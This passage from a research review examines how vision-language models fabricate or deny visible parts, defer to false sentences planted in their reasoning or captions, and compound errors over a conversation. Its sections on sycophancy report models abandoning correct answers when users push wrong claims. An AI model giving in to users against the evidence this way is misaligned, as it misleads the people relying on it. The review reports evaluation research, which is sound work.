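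Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing a word like "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the model gives the usual answer even without the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal in the picture is part of the cause. Warning the model that some images had unusual counts also raised accuracy by 4.3 points, to 53.8%. This is a larger gain than the one-sentence instruction gave the 2025 models, but the models were still far behind people.

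### Parts that someone has removed

MissingBench-Verified, the test in which annotators never denied a visible part, gives the best measure of fabrication in recent models. Luo and colleagues chose parts that an object needs to function, such as a bicycle's handlebar or an aircraft's vertical stabiliser. They erased one part from each photograph, using an image generator for 64% of the edits and a manual eraser for the rest. Each model received the original and the edited copy in separate requests, with the same question.

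If a model finds the handlebar in the paired original, it can recognize the part by name and from that angle, so neither the wording nor the photograph explains why it wrongly reports the same handlebar in the edited copy. The table shows five of the nine models.

| | Denied the part when it was visible | Reported the part after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.2% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.5% | 45.8% |
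| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.9% | 29.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.8% | 50.0% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 3.8% | 60.4% |
| Annotators | 0.0% | 2.4% |

For some models, the figure in the second column is dozens of times the figure in the first. In 73 of the 452 edited photographs, all nine models reported the removed part. The annotators' score is inflated because Luo and colleagues sent an image back for editing when most of the annotators still saw the part. But this re-editing can't explain why models report parts that people agree are gone.

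A low rate of false denial for expected parts is weak evidence that a model would detect an unexpected one. As on POPE, the model can often answer correctly based on what normally belongs in the picture.

When Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, the models left out 10% to 14% of the parts that were present. GPT-6.1 Sol left out 11.5%, although it denied almost none when the question named the part. Most of these omissions were therefore not denials, because the model would have confirmed the part if asked about it directly.

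The researchers also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector hadn't found the part. Placing the report before the question raised the average share of correct answers on edited images from 50.6% to 57.7%. Placing it after the model's first answer, with a request to reconsider, raised the share to 66.1%, but 44% to 85% of initial errors remained, depending on the model. The report was always true because the models received it only with edited images. Giving them a false report with the original photographs would show how easily a tool's error can lead a model to deny a part that is there.

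### Where expectation explains the errors poorly

The idea that models tend to report what they expect to see fits the broad pattern well. It predicts that they will rarely deny a kettle's spout, often report a spout that is missing, deny objects more often when they are out of place, as in ORIC, and overlook a fifth leg. But it doesn't fully explain several results.

Alzahrani and colleagues found a gap between errors on added parts and errors on removed parts. Expectation alone should cause similar errors in both cases, so the gap suggests that the kind of evidence matters too. An extra ear puts something new in the image, while a missing ear leaves only fur or background, which is a weaker signal. The formula above allows for this if a missing part gives less visual evidence than an added one, but then expectation explains only part of the difference.

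The results on the patterned grids are hard to explain by what models have learned from text. Vo and colleagues invented the patterns, so no model could have memorised them. Yet 43.45% of the time, the models gave the count that would fit the surrounding cells. An expectation must therefore be able to form from the rest of the picture, and it may not be a language prior.

Some errors also come from ordinary difficulty with counting. In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered images fell from 69% when the right answer was two to 20% when it was seven or more. A model can detect that something is wrong and still miscount. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), nearly all of the models did best at recognising that an image was anomalous, but most did worse at counting when the objects were counterintuitive.

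The effect of size is unclear too. Larger models might have stronger expectations if they have learned more about what is normal. Vo and colleagues found that larger models gave the usual answer more often in two families of open models. For example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave it 67.94% of the time and the 7B version 52.56%. In *CounterCount*, however, larger models gave the usual answer less often in every open family except Gemma-3. Better vision in larger models could offset stronger expectations, but neither result separates the two effects.

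The largest gap in the evidence is on false denial itself. MissingBench-Verified uses direct questions about parts that should be there, while the tests with surprising additions mostly use counting questions. Adding a second spout to the same kettles and asking "Is there a second spout?" would measure how often current models deny a visible part because they don't expect it.

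## Do models trust their own written reasoning over the image?

Open VLMs often follow a false sentence in their own reasoning even when the image plainly contradicts it. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten open models on photograph questions they could answer unaided. When their reasoning contained one false sentence, the models answered correctly only half the time. But nearly all of this evidence is about wrong colours, numbers and similar details, and very few known cases end with a model saying that something visible isn't there.

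Most of the models in these studies are thinking models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought, or reasoning in ordinary words, before the final answer. This reasoning often includes descriptions of the image. An early misreading stays in the text and can affect every later step, but the model still has access to the image and could correct the mistake.

### A black cap called red

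When asked the colour of a cap in a photograph, Kimi-VL-A3B, an open thinking model, correctly answers that it is black. Lyu and colleagues then gave it the same photograph but wrote the first sentence of its reasoning themselves, saying that the cap was red. The model continued from that sentence and answered "red".

They repeated this with 3,000 questions: 1,000 about photographs, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 mathematics problems printed as images. The photograph questions ask about colours, materials and states, such as whether someone's hair is long or short. For each question, they compared four ways of starting the reasoning:

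- no added sentence
- a neutral sentence, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question"
- a true sentence about the relevant detail
- a false sentence about that detail, which implies a particular wrong answer

The table gives averages for the ten models. For each model, it includes only the questions the model answered correctly both with no added sentence and after the true sentence.

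| | Photographs | Charts | Printed mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after the false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the wrong answer that the false sentence implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The neutral sentence shows how much interfering with the reasoning at all hurts accuracy. It lowered accuracy on photographs by about 6 points, though some of that is probably chance, because a model's answers vary between runs. The false sentence lowered accuracy by another 44.5 points. The models differed widely. Gemma-4-26B was still right on 84.0% of the photograph questions, and ERNIE-4.5-VL on 16.2%.

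Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain these errors. On photograph questions where a model had originally given its answer a probability of at least 99%, the average after the false sentence was 47.5%. On the 544 questions that all ten models could answer unaided, that average was 56.5%.

Models may catch false statements in their reasoning more easily in chart and math problems, because a wrong number tends to conflict with the printed ones or lead to an odd result. But a red cap is as plausible as a black one, so only the photograph can show that a sentence gives the wrong color.

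### The same fact in words

Lyu and colleagues also replaced each image with a text that contained the same fact. For photographs, the text described the whole scene and included the relevant detail among many others. The models overcame the false sentence 50% of the time with the photograph and 86% with the description. For InternVL3.5-8B, the rate rose from 46% to 93%. These models can therefore reject a sentence in their own reasoning, but they do so much less often when the evidence is an image.

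The comparison somewhat favours text, because a description has already put the relevant detail into words. In a subset of 500 descriptions, 110 didn't mention the detail, so the researchers added a clause that stated it. The gap between text and image was 49 points for those 110 and 31 points for the other 390, so the added clauses account for only a small part of the overall gap.

The gap was much smaller for charts (79% with text, 69% with images) and mathematics (87% and 78%). One model, Qwen3.6-35B, did better with photographs than with descriptions. In one example, it found a boy's hair in the photograph and correctly called it short, but when given the description, it accepted the false sentence and immediately stopped reasoning.

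### Wording, position and size

The exact wording and position of the false sentence both matter. The table shows how often five of the ten models still answered correctly on a subset of the photograph questions. In the last column, the false sentence is in the user's prompt and the model writes its reasoning from the start.

| Model | Plain sentence | "Looking at the image, …" | "The problem gives the following condition: …" | In the user's prompt |
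|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.6% | 79.5% | 90.3% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.3% | 35.4% | 28.2% | 69.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.2% | 42.2% | 7.8% | 24.1% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 16.9% | 4.5% | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 15.1% | 1.4% | 18.0% | 61.9% |

Adding "Looking at the image" lowered the average across all ten models from 47% to 34%. Thinking models often write such phrases themselves, so results with the plain sentence may understate how hard a real misreading is to correct.

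Moving the sentence from the model's reasoning to the user's prompt made Kimi-VL-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-VL far better at rejecting it, but made Gemma-4-26B far worse. Giving in to a user is therefore a separate weakness from trusting one's own reasoning over the image.

Lyu and colleagues compared four Qwen3.5 models and found that larger ones generally did better, but even the largest overcame the false sentence on only half of the photograph questions. The rates were 14% (2 billion parameters), 37% (4 billion), 37% (9 billion) and 50% (35 billion). The largest model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so total size is only a rough guide here. With text instead of photographs, the 4-billion model reached 89%.

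### Changing the image halfway through

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, looked at what happens when a model writes that it will check the image again. Their test, VisualSwap, uses 800 pairs of similar images, mostly diagrams, charts and exam questions. The same question has a different right answer for each image in a pair. The test has four steps:

1. The model reasons about the first image and reaches an answer.
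2. The researchers add a sentence to the end of its reasoning, such as "Wait, let me check the figure again".
3. They replace the first image with the second, which the model processes from scratch.
4. The model continues its reasoning and gives a final answer.

A model that really checks should now give the answer that fits the second image. The differences are easy enough to see, since five volunteers looked at 50 pairs each and found the relevant difference every time.

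The table compares this test with two others. In one, the model gets only the second image, with no earlier reasoning. In the other, the image changes in the same way, but the reminder comes in a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." The standard versions of these models follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning.

| Model | Second image alone | After the swap, reminder in its own reasoning | After the swap, reminder from the user |
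|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 67.5% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 75.8% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 82.8% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 84.4% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The last model's accuracy falls about 50 points, from 84.4% on the second images alone to 34.1%, and the user's reminder fully restores it. Shi and colleagues give the starting figure as 88.8%, but that is the model's score on the first images.

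The thinking versions lose much more accuracy than the standard ones, and the amount of text seems to be part of the reason. On one set of problems, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 93.5% with none of its earlier reasoning, 75.0% with the first quarter of it and 29.5% with all of it. Even when the second image was completely unrelated, the model often missed the change. It noticed in 35.6% of cases when it reminded itself and in 98.3% when the user reminded it.

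The user's message works because of its content and position together. Inserting only the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's raised accuracy from 34.1% to 37.9%. A warning inside the reasoning that the image didn't match and needed inspection raised it to 47.8%. A real user turn raised it to 85.4%.

Swapping the image is artificial, since the picture stays the same in normal use. But the swap helps isolate the effect of the earlier reasoning, because the model can usually read the second image without that reasoning. Without a swap, the model would be rechecking an image it had misread, and a second look might fail for the same reason as the first.

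Both studies also depend on inserting text into the model's reasoning, which the companies behind closed models don't allow. Shi and colleagues could test Gemini 3 Flash Preview only with the user's reminder. It scored 86.1% with the reminder and 88.5% without it. This doesn't show what happens when the model rechecks an image without being told to. Neither study has a comparable result for any GPT or Claude model.

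### Which part of the old reasoning matters?

In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same image pairs to find out what makes a model keep its earlier answer. They gave each of 16 models a new image and the reasoning it had written about the old one, with different parts of that reasoning deleted.

Deleting the sentences with observations and deductions, such as the size of an angle, had by far the largest effect. The share of correct answers rose 44 percentage points more than when the researchers deleted the same amount of other text. Deleting only the final answer hardly changed which answer the models preferred. Models therefore seem to repeat the old answer mainly because they derive it again from the observations they wrote down.

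Old reasoning can still influence a model that has given the right answer. Fan and colleagues took responses in which the model had correctly switched to the new answer, deleted the new observations and let the model continue. It gave the old answer 69% of the time, even though the new image was still there, compared with 7% when it had never had the old reasoning.

### How early do models settle on an answer?

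In those experiments, the researchers either wrote the false text or made true text false by changing the image. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the models' own first answers. They gave 18 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and science, cut off the reasoning after each step and measured which option the model preferred at that point.

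One study found answer inertia, a tendency for later reasoning to reinforce an early answer instead of revising it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking typically settled on its final answer after one reasoning step when that answer was wrong, and after six when it was right.

Settling early isn't a fault in itself, because a model that recognises the answer at once has nothing to revise. A more useful measure is what Sánchez Villegas and colleagues call net gain:

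net gain = share of wrong first answers that reasoning corrects − share of right first answers that it overturns

The table shows this for two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on 436 mathematics problems, including geometry. The researchers gave the models each problem once with a full written description and once with everything in the image, including the question.

| Version and format | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers overturned | Net gain |
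|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, full description | 96 of 164 | 30 of 272 | 0.48 |
| Thinking, full description | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Standard, everything in the image | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Thinking, everything in the image | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

Reasoning corrected about half or more of the wrong first answers, so answer inertia is not absolute. Reasoning helped less when all the information was in the image, and in that case both versions changed more of their right answers to wrong ones.

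However, these corrections are weak evidence that a model can fix a misreading. With the full description, the thinking version got only 127 of the 436 problems right before it reasoned, or 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its first answers were probably guesses, and giving up a guess is different from rejecting something it has written about the picture.

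In one example from Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, the model wrote a false description itself. Two lines cross, and the angles marked 1 and 2 are opposite each other, so both are 50°. Before reasoning, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking picked 50°. It then wrote that the two angles lie side by side on a straight line, and it answered 130°. The model kept the false description and dropped its correct first answer, which fits the finding by Fan and colleagues that written observations matter more than the answer. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues instead present the example as an early mistake that the model never revisits.

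Models can still do better with reasoning than without it, as all four models did in *From Perception to Integration* (2026). The paper tested them on matched pairs of images and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both right.

### Has the model stopped looking?

Researchers disagree about why models favor written text over the image. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much the model draws on it. The sum of the weights on the image tokens roughly measures how much the model is using the image.

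Shi and colleagues blame weak attention to the image. They compared the 100 tokens before a reminder with the 100 after it. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, attention to the image rose by 1.07 after the model's own reminder and by 2.21 after the user's. That is only a correlation, but they also doubled the weights on the image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and its accuracy after the swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is good evidence that weak attention is part of the cause, but it is probably not the whole cause, because 54.8% is still well below the 75.8% the model scores on the second images alone.

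Lyu and colleagues found that misled models still attended to the image. They compared runs in which a model followed the false sentence with runs in which the model overcame it, using four models and three types of question. In nine of the twelve comparisons, attention to the image did not clearly differ. In the other three, it was 30% to 36% higher in the successful runs.

For two of the models, they also measured attention to the object the question was about. When MiMo-VL-7B followed the false sentence, the object received 3.9 times as much attention as an equal area elsewhere in the image, about the same as the 3.8 times when it answered correctly. For InternVL3.5-8B, the ratio was 1.5 when it followed the false sentence and 3.1 when it answered correctly, so attention to the object may well matter in that model. Doubling attention to the image changed the two models' overall success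 rates by less than 3 points.

The misled runs rarely showed doubt. Two AI models labelled a sample of 3,000 runs. Among those that ended with the false answer, one labeller found that 2% mentioned a conflict with the image, and the other found 7%. Even when a model overcame the false sentence, it usually used the correct detail without mentioning the contradiction.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments test different situations. In VisualSwap, the model has already written a long argument that competes with the image for attention. In the other study, the image competes with only one sentence, so a lack of attention is less likely to be the problem. The researchers also used different models, and Shi and colleagues doubled attention in every layer, while Lyu and colleagues doubled it only in the middle layers.

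Attention to an object also doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right information about it. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the true detail from a model's internal state just after the false sentence. The classifier did about as well as a program given only the false sentence's content when tested on InternVL3.5-8B, and about 11 points better than that program on MiMo-VL-7B.

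### Which remedies work?

Lyu and colleagues tried three remedies on the same two models. First, they doubled attention to the image. Second, they added the cue "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false sentence. Third, they fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning in which a false sentence is followed by a check against the image and the right answer. As a control, they also fine-tuned the models on examples that used the same questions but started with a true sentence.

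The table shows how often each model overcame a false sentence on questions about photographs, charts and mathematics that weren't in the training examples. The figures for the cue combine the results for all three types.

| Remedy | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 70.3% |
| Doubling attention to the image | 58.4% | 70.8% |
| Adding a cue to check | 75.1% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true sentences (control) | 69.6% | 58.8% |
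| Fine-tuning on recovery from false sentences | 88.4% | 85.2% |

The cue helped all ten models with photographs, by 2 to 15 points, but it made some models worse at tasks with several steps. Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on charts fell from 83.3% to 68.8%. After a true sentence, it answered every chart question correctly without the cue but got about a fifth of them wrong with it. In one case, it confirmed that the sentence matched the chart and then answered "True" instead of doing the calculation the question asked for. So some of the harm comes from distraction rather than from doubting correct observations.

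Fine-tuning on recovery worked best. The fine-tuned models still answered 96.2% and 93.5% of the questions correctly after a true sentence, which suggests they hadn't just learned to reject whatever the first sentence says. The training also helped with false sentences that began "Looking at the image", which weren't in the training examples. InternVL3.5-8B's success rate on those rose from 43.8% to 87.3%.

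The comparison with the control overstates the benefit of recovery training, because the control models more often ran out of space before answering and the researchers counted those runs as failures. Among finished answers to all the test questions, InternVL3.5-8B was right 83.5% of the time after recovery training and 72.4% after control training. For MiMo-VL-7B, the figures were 89.1% and 75.4%. These gaps are still large, but they are roughly half as big as when unfinished answers are included.

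Another option is to hide the old reasoning. Fan and colleagues blocked five Qwen models from attending to it when the models worked out a new answer. The models then gave the old answer 3.7% of the time, down from 39.2%, and the right answer 53.6% of the time, up from 35.3%. About 43% of the answers were still wrong in some other way, so removing the misleading text doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the image. Asking the models to look again didn't reliably improve their answers.

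Hiding the old reasoning makes sense when the image has changed, but in ordinary use it would also remove correct observations. Recovery training avoids that problem, but its test uses a single false sentence in a fixed place. Mistakes that a model makes halfway through its own reasoning may be harder to catch.

### From a wrong colour to a denial

Calling a black cap red contradicts the image but doesn't deny that an object is present. In all the photograph questions in that study, the false sentence changes a detail rather than removing an object. A closer test would start the reasoning with "There is no spoon in the image" when the spoon is in plain view, but none of these studies includes one.

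Wrong objects may be even harder to correct than wrong colours. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in the reasoning of five open models about 100 short videos. The models built on the error in 76% to 92% of cases when the first step named the wrong object, and in 50% to 72% when it gave a wrong attribute, such as a colour. They explicitly corrected either type of error in at most 7% of cases. This was a hard test, because the researchers chose errors that were plausible to each model. A model that accepts the wrong object also overlooks the real one, but this is an omission, not a denial.

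VisualSwap contains one explicit denial that follows from a model's own first answer. Asked whether a bar labelled "Burlywood" is the shortest in a chart, the model correctly answers that it isn't. The researchers then swap in a chart where Burlywood is the shortest, but the model repeats the old lengths and again answers that Burlywood is not the minimum. The model is denying something plainly visible, but it is a comparison between bars, and the denial occurs only because the researchers changed the chart.

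Reasoning can also preserve the opposite mistake. The questions in *PVFH-Bench* (2026) assume that an absent object is in the image. One model described a possible match as "a newspaper or a large magazine", then worked out the object's position without further questioning whether it was there. What a model assumes or writes first therefore partly determines whether its reasoning leads to denial or fabrication.

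*VERDICT* (2026) contains the clearest example of a model denying an object. It describes a method in which AI agents check each step of a model's reasoning against the image to prevent mistakes. In the example, the model has to count the blinds on two windows. Without the agents, it counts a white blind that partly covers the left window. With them, it looks again, decides that the blind isn't well enough confirmed and answers zero. The paper attributes the wrong answer to the agents' demand for visual precision, and gives the case as an example of a failure, not a measure of how often it happens.

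## Do models hold to an earlier answer in a conversation?

VLMs often repeat an earlier mistake while it is still in the conversation, but often contradict it when asked about it in a new conversation. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, correctly answered "no" to 82% of questions about absent objects, but to only 1% when an earlier reply in the conversation had mentioned the object. Most of the evidence is about models accepting something that isn't there. None of the studies below tests for false denials in the same way, with an earlier reply that says a visible object is absent.

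### How one mistake leads to the next

Hallucination snowballing happens when an error in one reply becomes a premise for the next. *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhong, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model helping a visually impaired person cross a street. The model describes the scene wrongly, then relies on that description and advises the person to cross. When asked directly, it gives the right advice.

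Their benchmark, MMHalSnowball, was the first systematic test of this problem. They built its 4,973 items in four steps:

1. Take a question and its answer from GQA, a collection of questions about photographs.
2. Have ChatGPT replace the answer with a false one, such as "red" for the colour of blue trousers.
3. Have ChatGPT write a description of the whole picture that includes the false detail.
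4. Present this description as the model's own earlier reply, then ask the original question.

For questions about absent objects, ChatGPT instead suggested an object that would suit the scene but wasn't in it. The table shows accuracy when the question was asked on its own and after three kinds of earlier exchange.

| Model | Question alone | After a true description | After an unrelated exchange | After the false description |
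|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 71.2% | 89.3% | 65.4% | 15.0% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 93.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 62.1% | 75.4% | 56.5% | 21.4% |

An unrelated exchange lowered these models' accuracy by at most 6 points, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the collapse. True descriptions raised accuracy by 13 to 18 points. The models seem to take the answer from the text whenever it contains one, which helps if the text is right.

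GPT-4V, the only closed model in the test, fell much less, from 60.5% to 52.0%. The drop may understate the effect because GPT-4V refused about 12% of the questions when asked them on their own. A better measure counts only the questions that a model answered correctly on their own. GPT-4V switched to the planted answer on 23% of those, and LLaVA-1.5 on 78%. Some of this switching is chance, since LLaVA-1.5 also switched to the planted answer on 15% of those questions after an unrelated exchange.

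ChatGPT wrote the false descriptions, so this doesn't quite test whether models hold to their own statements. In a smaller trial, Zhong and colleagues used errors that GPT-4V, LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 had made in their own descriptions. On questions the models could answer correctly when asked separately, more than 59% of the answers repeated the error.

### What the planted errors are

MMHalSnowball has four types of planted error. The item counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages, and the arrows show accuracy before and after the false description.

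| Planted error | Items | LLaVA-1.5-7B | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| An absent object is present | 1,319 | 81.7% → 1.1% | 90.1% → 85.5% |
| One object replaces another | 1,128 | 60.8% → 9.2% | 48.3% → 39.8% |
| Wrong attribute or action | 1,208 | 56.0% → 10.2% | 41.6% → 34.2% |
| Wrong position or relation | 1,318 | 83.8% → 38.1% | 58.5% → 45.2% |

So 1,319 items lead the model to accept something absent, and no type is designed to make it deny something visible. Zhong and colleagues include such denials in their definition of an object error, but they built those items by swapping one noun for another, so a model that accepts the swap omits the visible object rather than denying it.

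LLaVA-1.5's 1.1% probably overstates how easily a planted denial would spread. The planted answer to those questions is "yes", and Zhong and colleagues suspect that the models accepted it more easily because they tend to answer "yes". The same tendency would make a planted denial harder to accept. The pattern also differs between models, since GPT-4V was most resistant to invented objects.

### Six turns instead of two

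Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, extended the idea to conversations with six questions. They made 4,992 conversations and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. The questions follow a fixed plan:

1. Ask about a basic fact, such as what an object is.
2. Ask about a finer detail or a spatial relation.
3. Ask a question that assumes something false, such as why an absent animal is running.
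4. Refer to the false detail with a word like "it".
5. Ask for a conclusion based on the false detail.
6. Tell the model to look closely at the image again.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.4% | 31.6% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0% | 33.3% | 57.0% | 26.7% | 9.4% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 35.0% | 51.0% | 24.3% | 10.6% | 74.4% |
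| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 39.0% | 46.7% | 51.9% | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.1% | 37.5% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% | 76.4% |
| Seed-1.6 | 65.6% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 78.3% |

Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash often reject the false assumption at first but accept it two turns later. The performance of Kimi K2.5 and Seed-1.6 barely declines, so snowballing isn't inevitable. Still, even Seed-1.6 answered turns 3, 4 and 5 all correctly in only 41.7% of the conversations.

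Jiang and colleagues conclude that the accumulated text suppresses what the model sees, and that the model can recover when told to look again. The recovery agrees with VisualSwap, in which a user's request to recheck the image restored much of the lost accuracy. But the question changes at each turn, and none of the later questions was also tested without the conversation before it. Nine of the 11 models did better on turn 6 than on turn 1, when nothing could yet have misled them, so the last question may be easier. The drop at turn 2 could likewise come from harder questions.

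The false details are swapped objects, changed attributes and reversed relations, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many conversations use each. Every conversation prompts the model at turn 3 to accept something that isn't in the picture. None of these changes removes a visible object, so probably almost none of the conversations plainly deny that a visible object is there. The right reply at turn 3 is often that no such thing is there, so a model prone to denying things could score well.

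MM-Snowball also mixes pressure from the user, who introduces the false assumption, with pressure from the model's own replies, which then build on it. Other experiments more directly vary what the user or an accompanying text says.

### When the user is wrong

In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user keeps making the same mistake. Each of their 1,080 conversations starts with three questions that describe an object correctly, followed by seven that describe it wrongly. For example, the user might call a train a bus and ask whether "the bus" is at a station. They measured how often 20 models corrected the user.

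Correction rates ranged from about 1% for a small LLaVA-OneVision model to 69% for Qwen-VL-Max. The average across models was 56% for a wrong identity, 41% for a wrong attribute and 15% for a wrong location. The models contradicted the accurate descriptions in the first three questions only about 1% of the time, so a high correction rate doesn't come from contradicting everything.

A model that doesn't correct the user may still have recognized the train. GPT-5.4's answer about the "bus" was that it appeared to be at a platform, which is helpful if the user just used the wrong word. GPT-5 corrected only 8% of the false descriptions here, although it got 47% of the turn-3 questions right in MM-Snowball. The two tests use different images and questions, but a likely reason for the gap is that a model can answer most of the questions about the "bus" without identifying the vehicle.

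The most useful test for snowballing is to compare how often a model corrects the first wrong description and the seventh. Everything before the first is correct, but by the seventh the model may have gone along with the error six times. Correction rates fell by more than 5 percentage points between the two in ten of the 20 models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's rate fell from 30% to 14% and GPT-5.4's from 37% to 27%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's stayed at about 65%. Repeated agreement may therefore make some models less likely to object, though the user's persistence could have the same effect.

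### Does an earlier correct answer protect the model?

If models strongly defended their earlier answers, a correct first answer should make them harder to mislead. Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Talked Out of the Truth* with five models that reason before answering. They measured sycophancy, which is when a model gives in to the user despite the evidence. Their questions covered clocks, pathology images, mathematical figures and social stereotypes, and they kept only those that a model had answered correctly without pressure.

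In one version, the user made a wrong claim while asking the question. In the other, the model first answered correctly, and the user then made the claim with the model's answer and reasoning still visible to the model. The table shows how often the final answer switched to the user's wrong one, averaged over five ways of making the claim.

| Model | Claim comes with the question | Claim comes after the model's correct answer |
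|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 43.4% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.0% | 23.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 59.6% | 54.5% |
| Grok 4.2 Reasoning | 36.9% | 10.8% |

Only Grok became much harder to mislead after giving an answer. Claude and Gemini were misled more often. The second version also asks the model to reconsider, which may suggest that its first answer was wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having already answered. But it is good evidence that models don't generally defend their earlier answers.

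Flatly stating the wrong answer was the most effective form of pressure on average, ahead of claiming expertise or appealing to what other people think. It remained the most effective when Islam and colleagues reworded the messages.

The pathology questions come closest to inducing a false denial. They have yes/no answers, and the user always claims the wrong one, so when a feature is present, the user pushes the model to deny it. Claude accepted the user's claim in its reasoning on 76% of these questions when the claim came with the question and on 96% when it came afterwards. However, these figures also include questions where the user pushed the model towards a false "yes".

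Many of the models' correct answers about pathology may also have been guesses, and it is reasonable to give up a guess when a user disagrees. Before any pressure, GPT-5.4 Mini got 83 of the 150 questions right (55%), and Gemini did best with 99.

Islam and colleagues also took cases in which a model had changed its answer under all five forms of pressure. They left the user's claim in place but replaced the model's reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written earlier. This restored 79% of the right answers in mathematics but only 31% in pathology. Written reasoning can evidently help a model keep a conclusion that follows from several steps, but it helps less with a direct judgment about an image.

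### When the text beside the image is wrong

A false caption or retrieved document can mislead a model even if neither the model nor the user has claimed anything. Lai and Huang tested this in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) with 499 strange images and 499 ordinary ones. For the strange images, the false text described what people would normally expect. For example, a caption for a picture of a five-legged dog might say the dog has four legs.

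They compared giving the model everything at once with a two-step method. In the first step, a model describes what it sees that is relevant to the question. In the second, it gets this description and the text, then answers the question. They ran the two-step method both with the false text shown in the first step and with the text held back until the second. The table gives accuracy on the strange images.

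| Model | Image only | Image and false text together | Two steps, text shown from the start | Two steps, text held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, standard | 56.2% | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
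| Kimi K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |

The last two columns differ only in when the model sees the text, so they best isolate the effect of reading it before describing the image. Withholding the text until after the description improved GPT-5.1's result by about 20 points and those of four other models by 3 to 8, but it made Kimi K2.5's worse. Most of GPT-5.1's rise from 7.9% to 84.2% came from splitting the task rather than from withholding the text.

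Only GPT-5.1 did worse with the false text than with no text. The other five models improved, perhaps because the text drew attention to the relevant detail, or because the prompt with the false text also included an instruction to trust the image. On ordinary images, where the false text contradicted both the picture and common sense, GPT-5.1 fell from 64% to 39%. Expectations can't explain that drop, so the text itself must have influenced the model's answers.

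The influence of false text depends heavily on its wording. GPT-5.1 scored 7.9% with the original false text, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote. When Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new false text for 100 of the strange images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with image and text together. The 7.9% therefore shows how badly one set of captions can mislead the model, and is not a general rate.

### Models that deny what they have just described

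Han, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, found that models readily contradict themselves. They asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe a living room, and it mentioned a dining table and a potted plant that weren't there. When they then asked, "Is there a dining table in the image?", the model answered "no", and it also denied that there was a plant.

The researchers checked 100 of these short answers by hand. When LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" about an object from its own description, it was right 94% of the time, and its "yes" answers were right 97% of the time. For attributes and relations, between 74% and 82% of its answers were right. In the 6% of object denials that were wrong, the model had reported the object correctly and then denied it. The sample is too small to give a precise rate, but it shows that a contradiction doesn't always mean the description was wrong.

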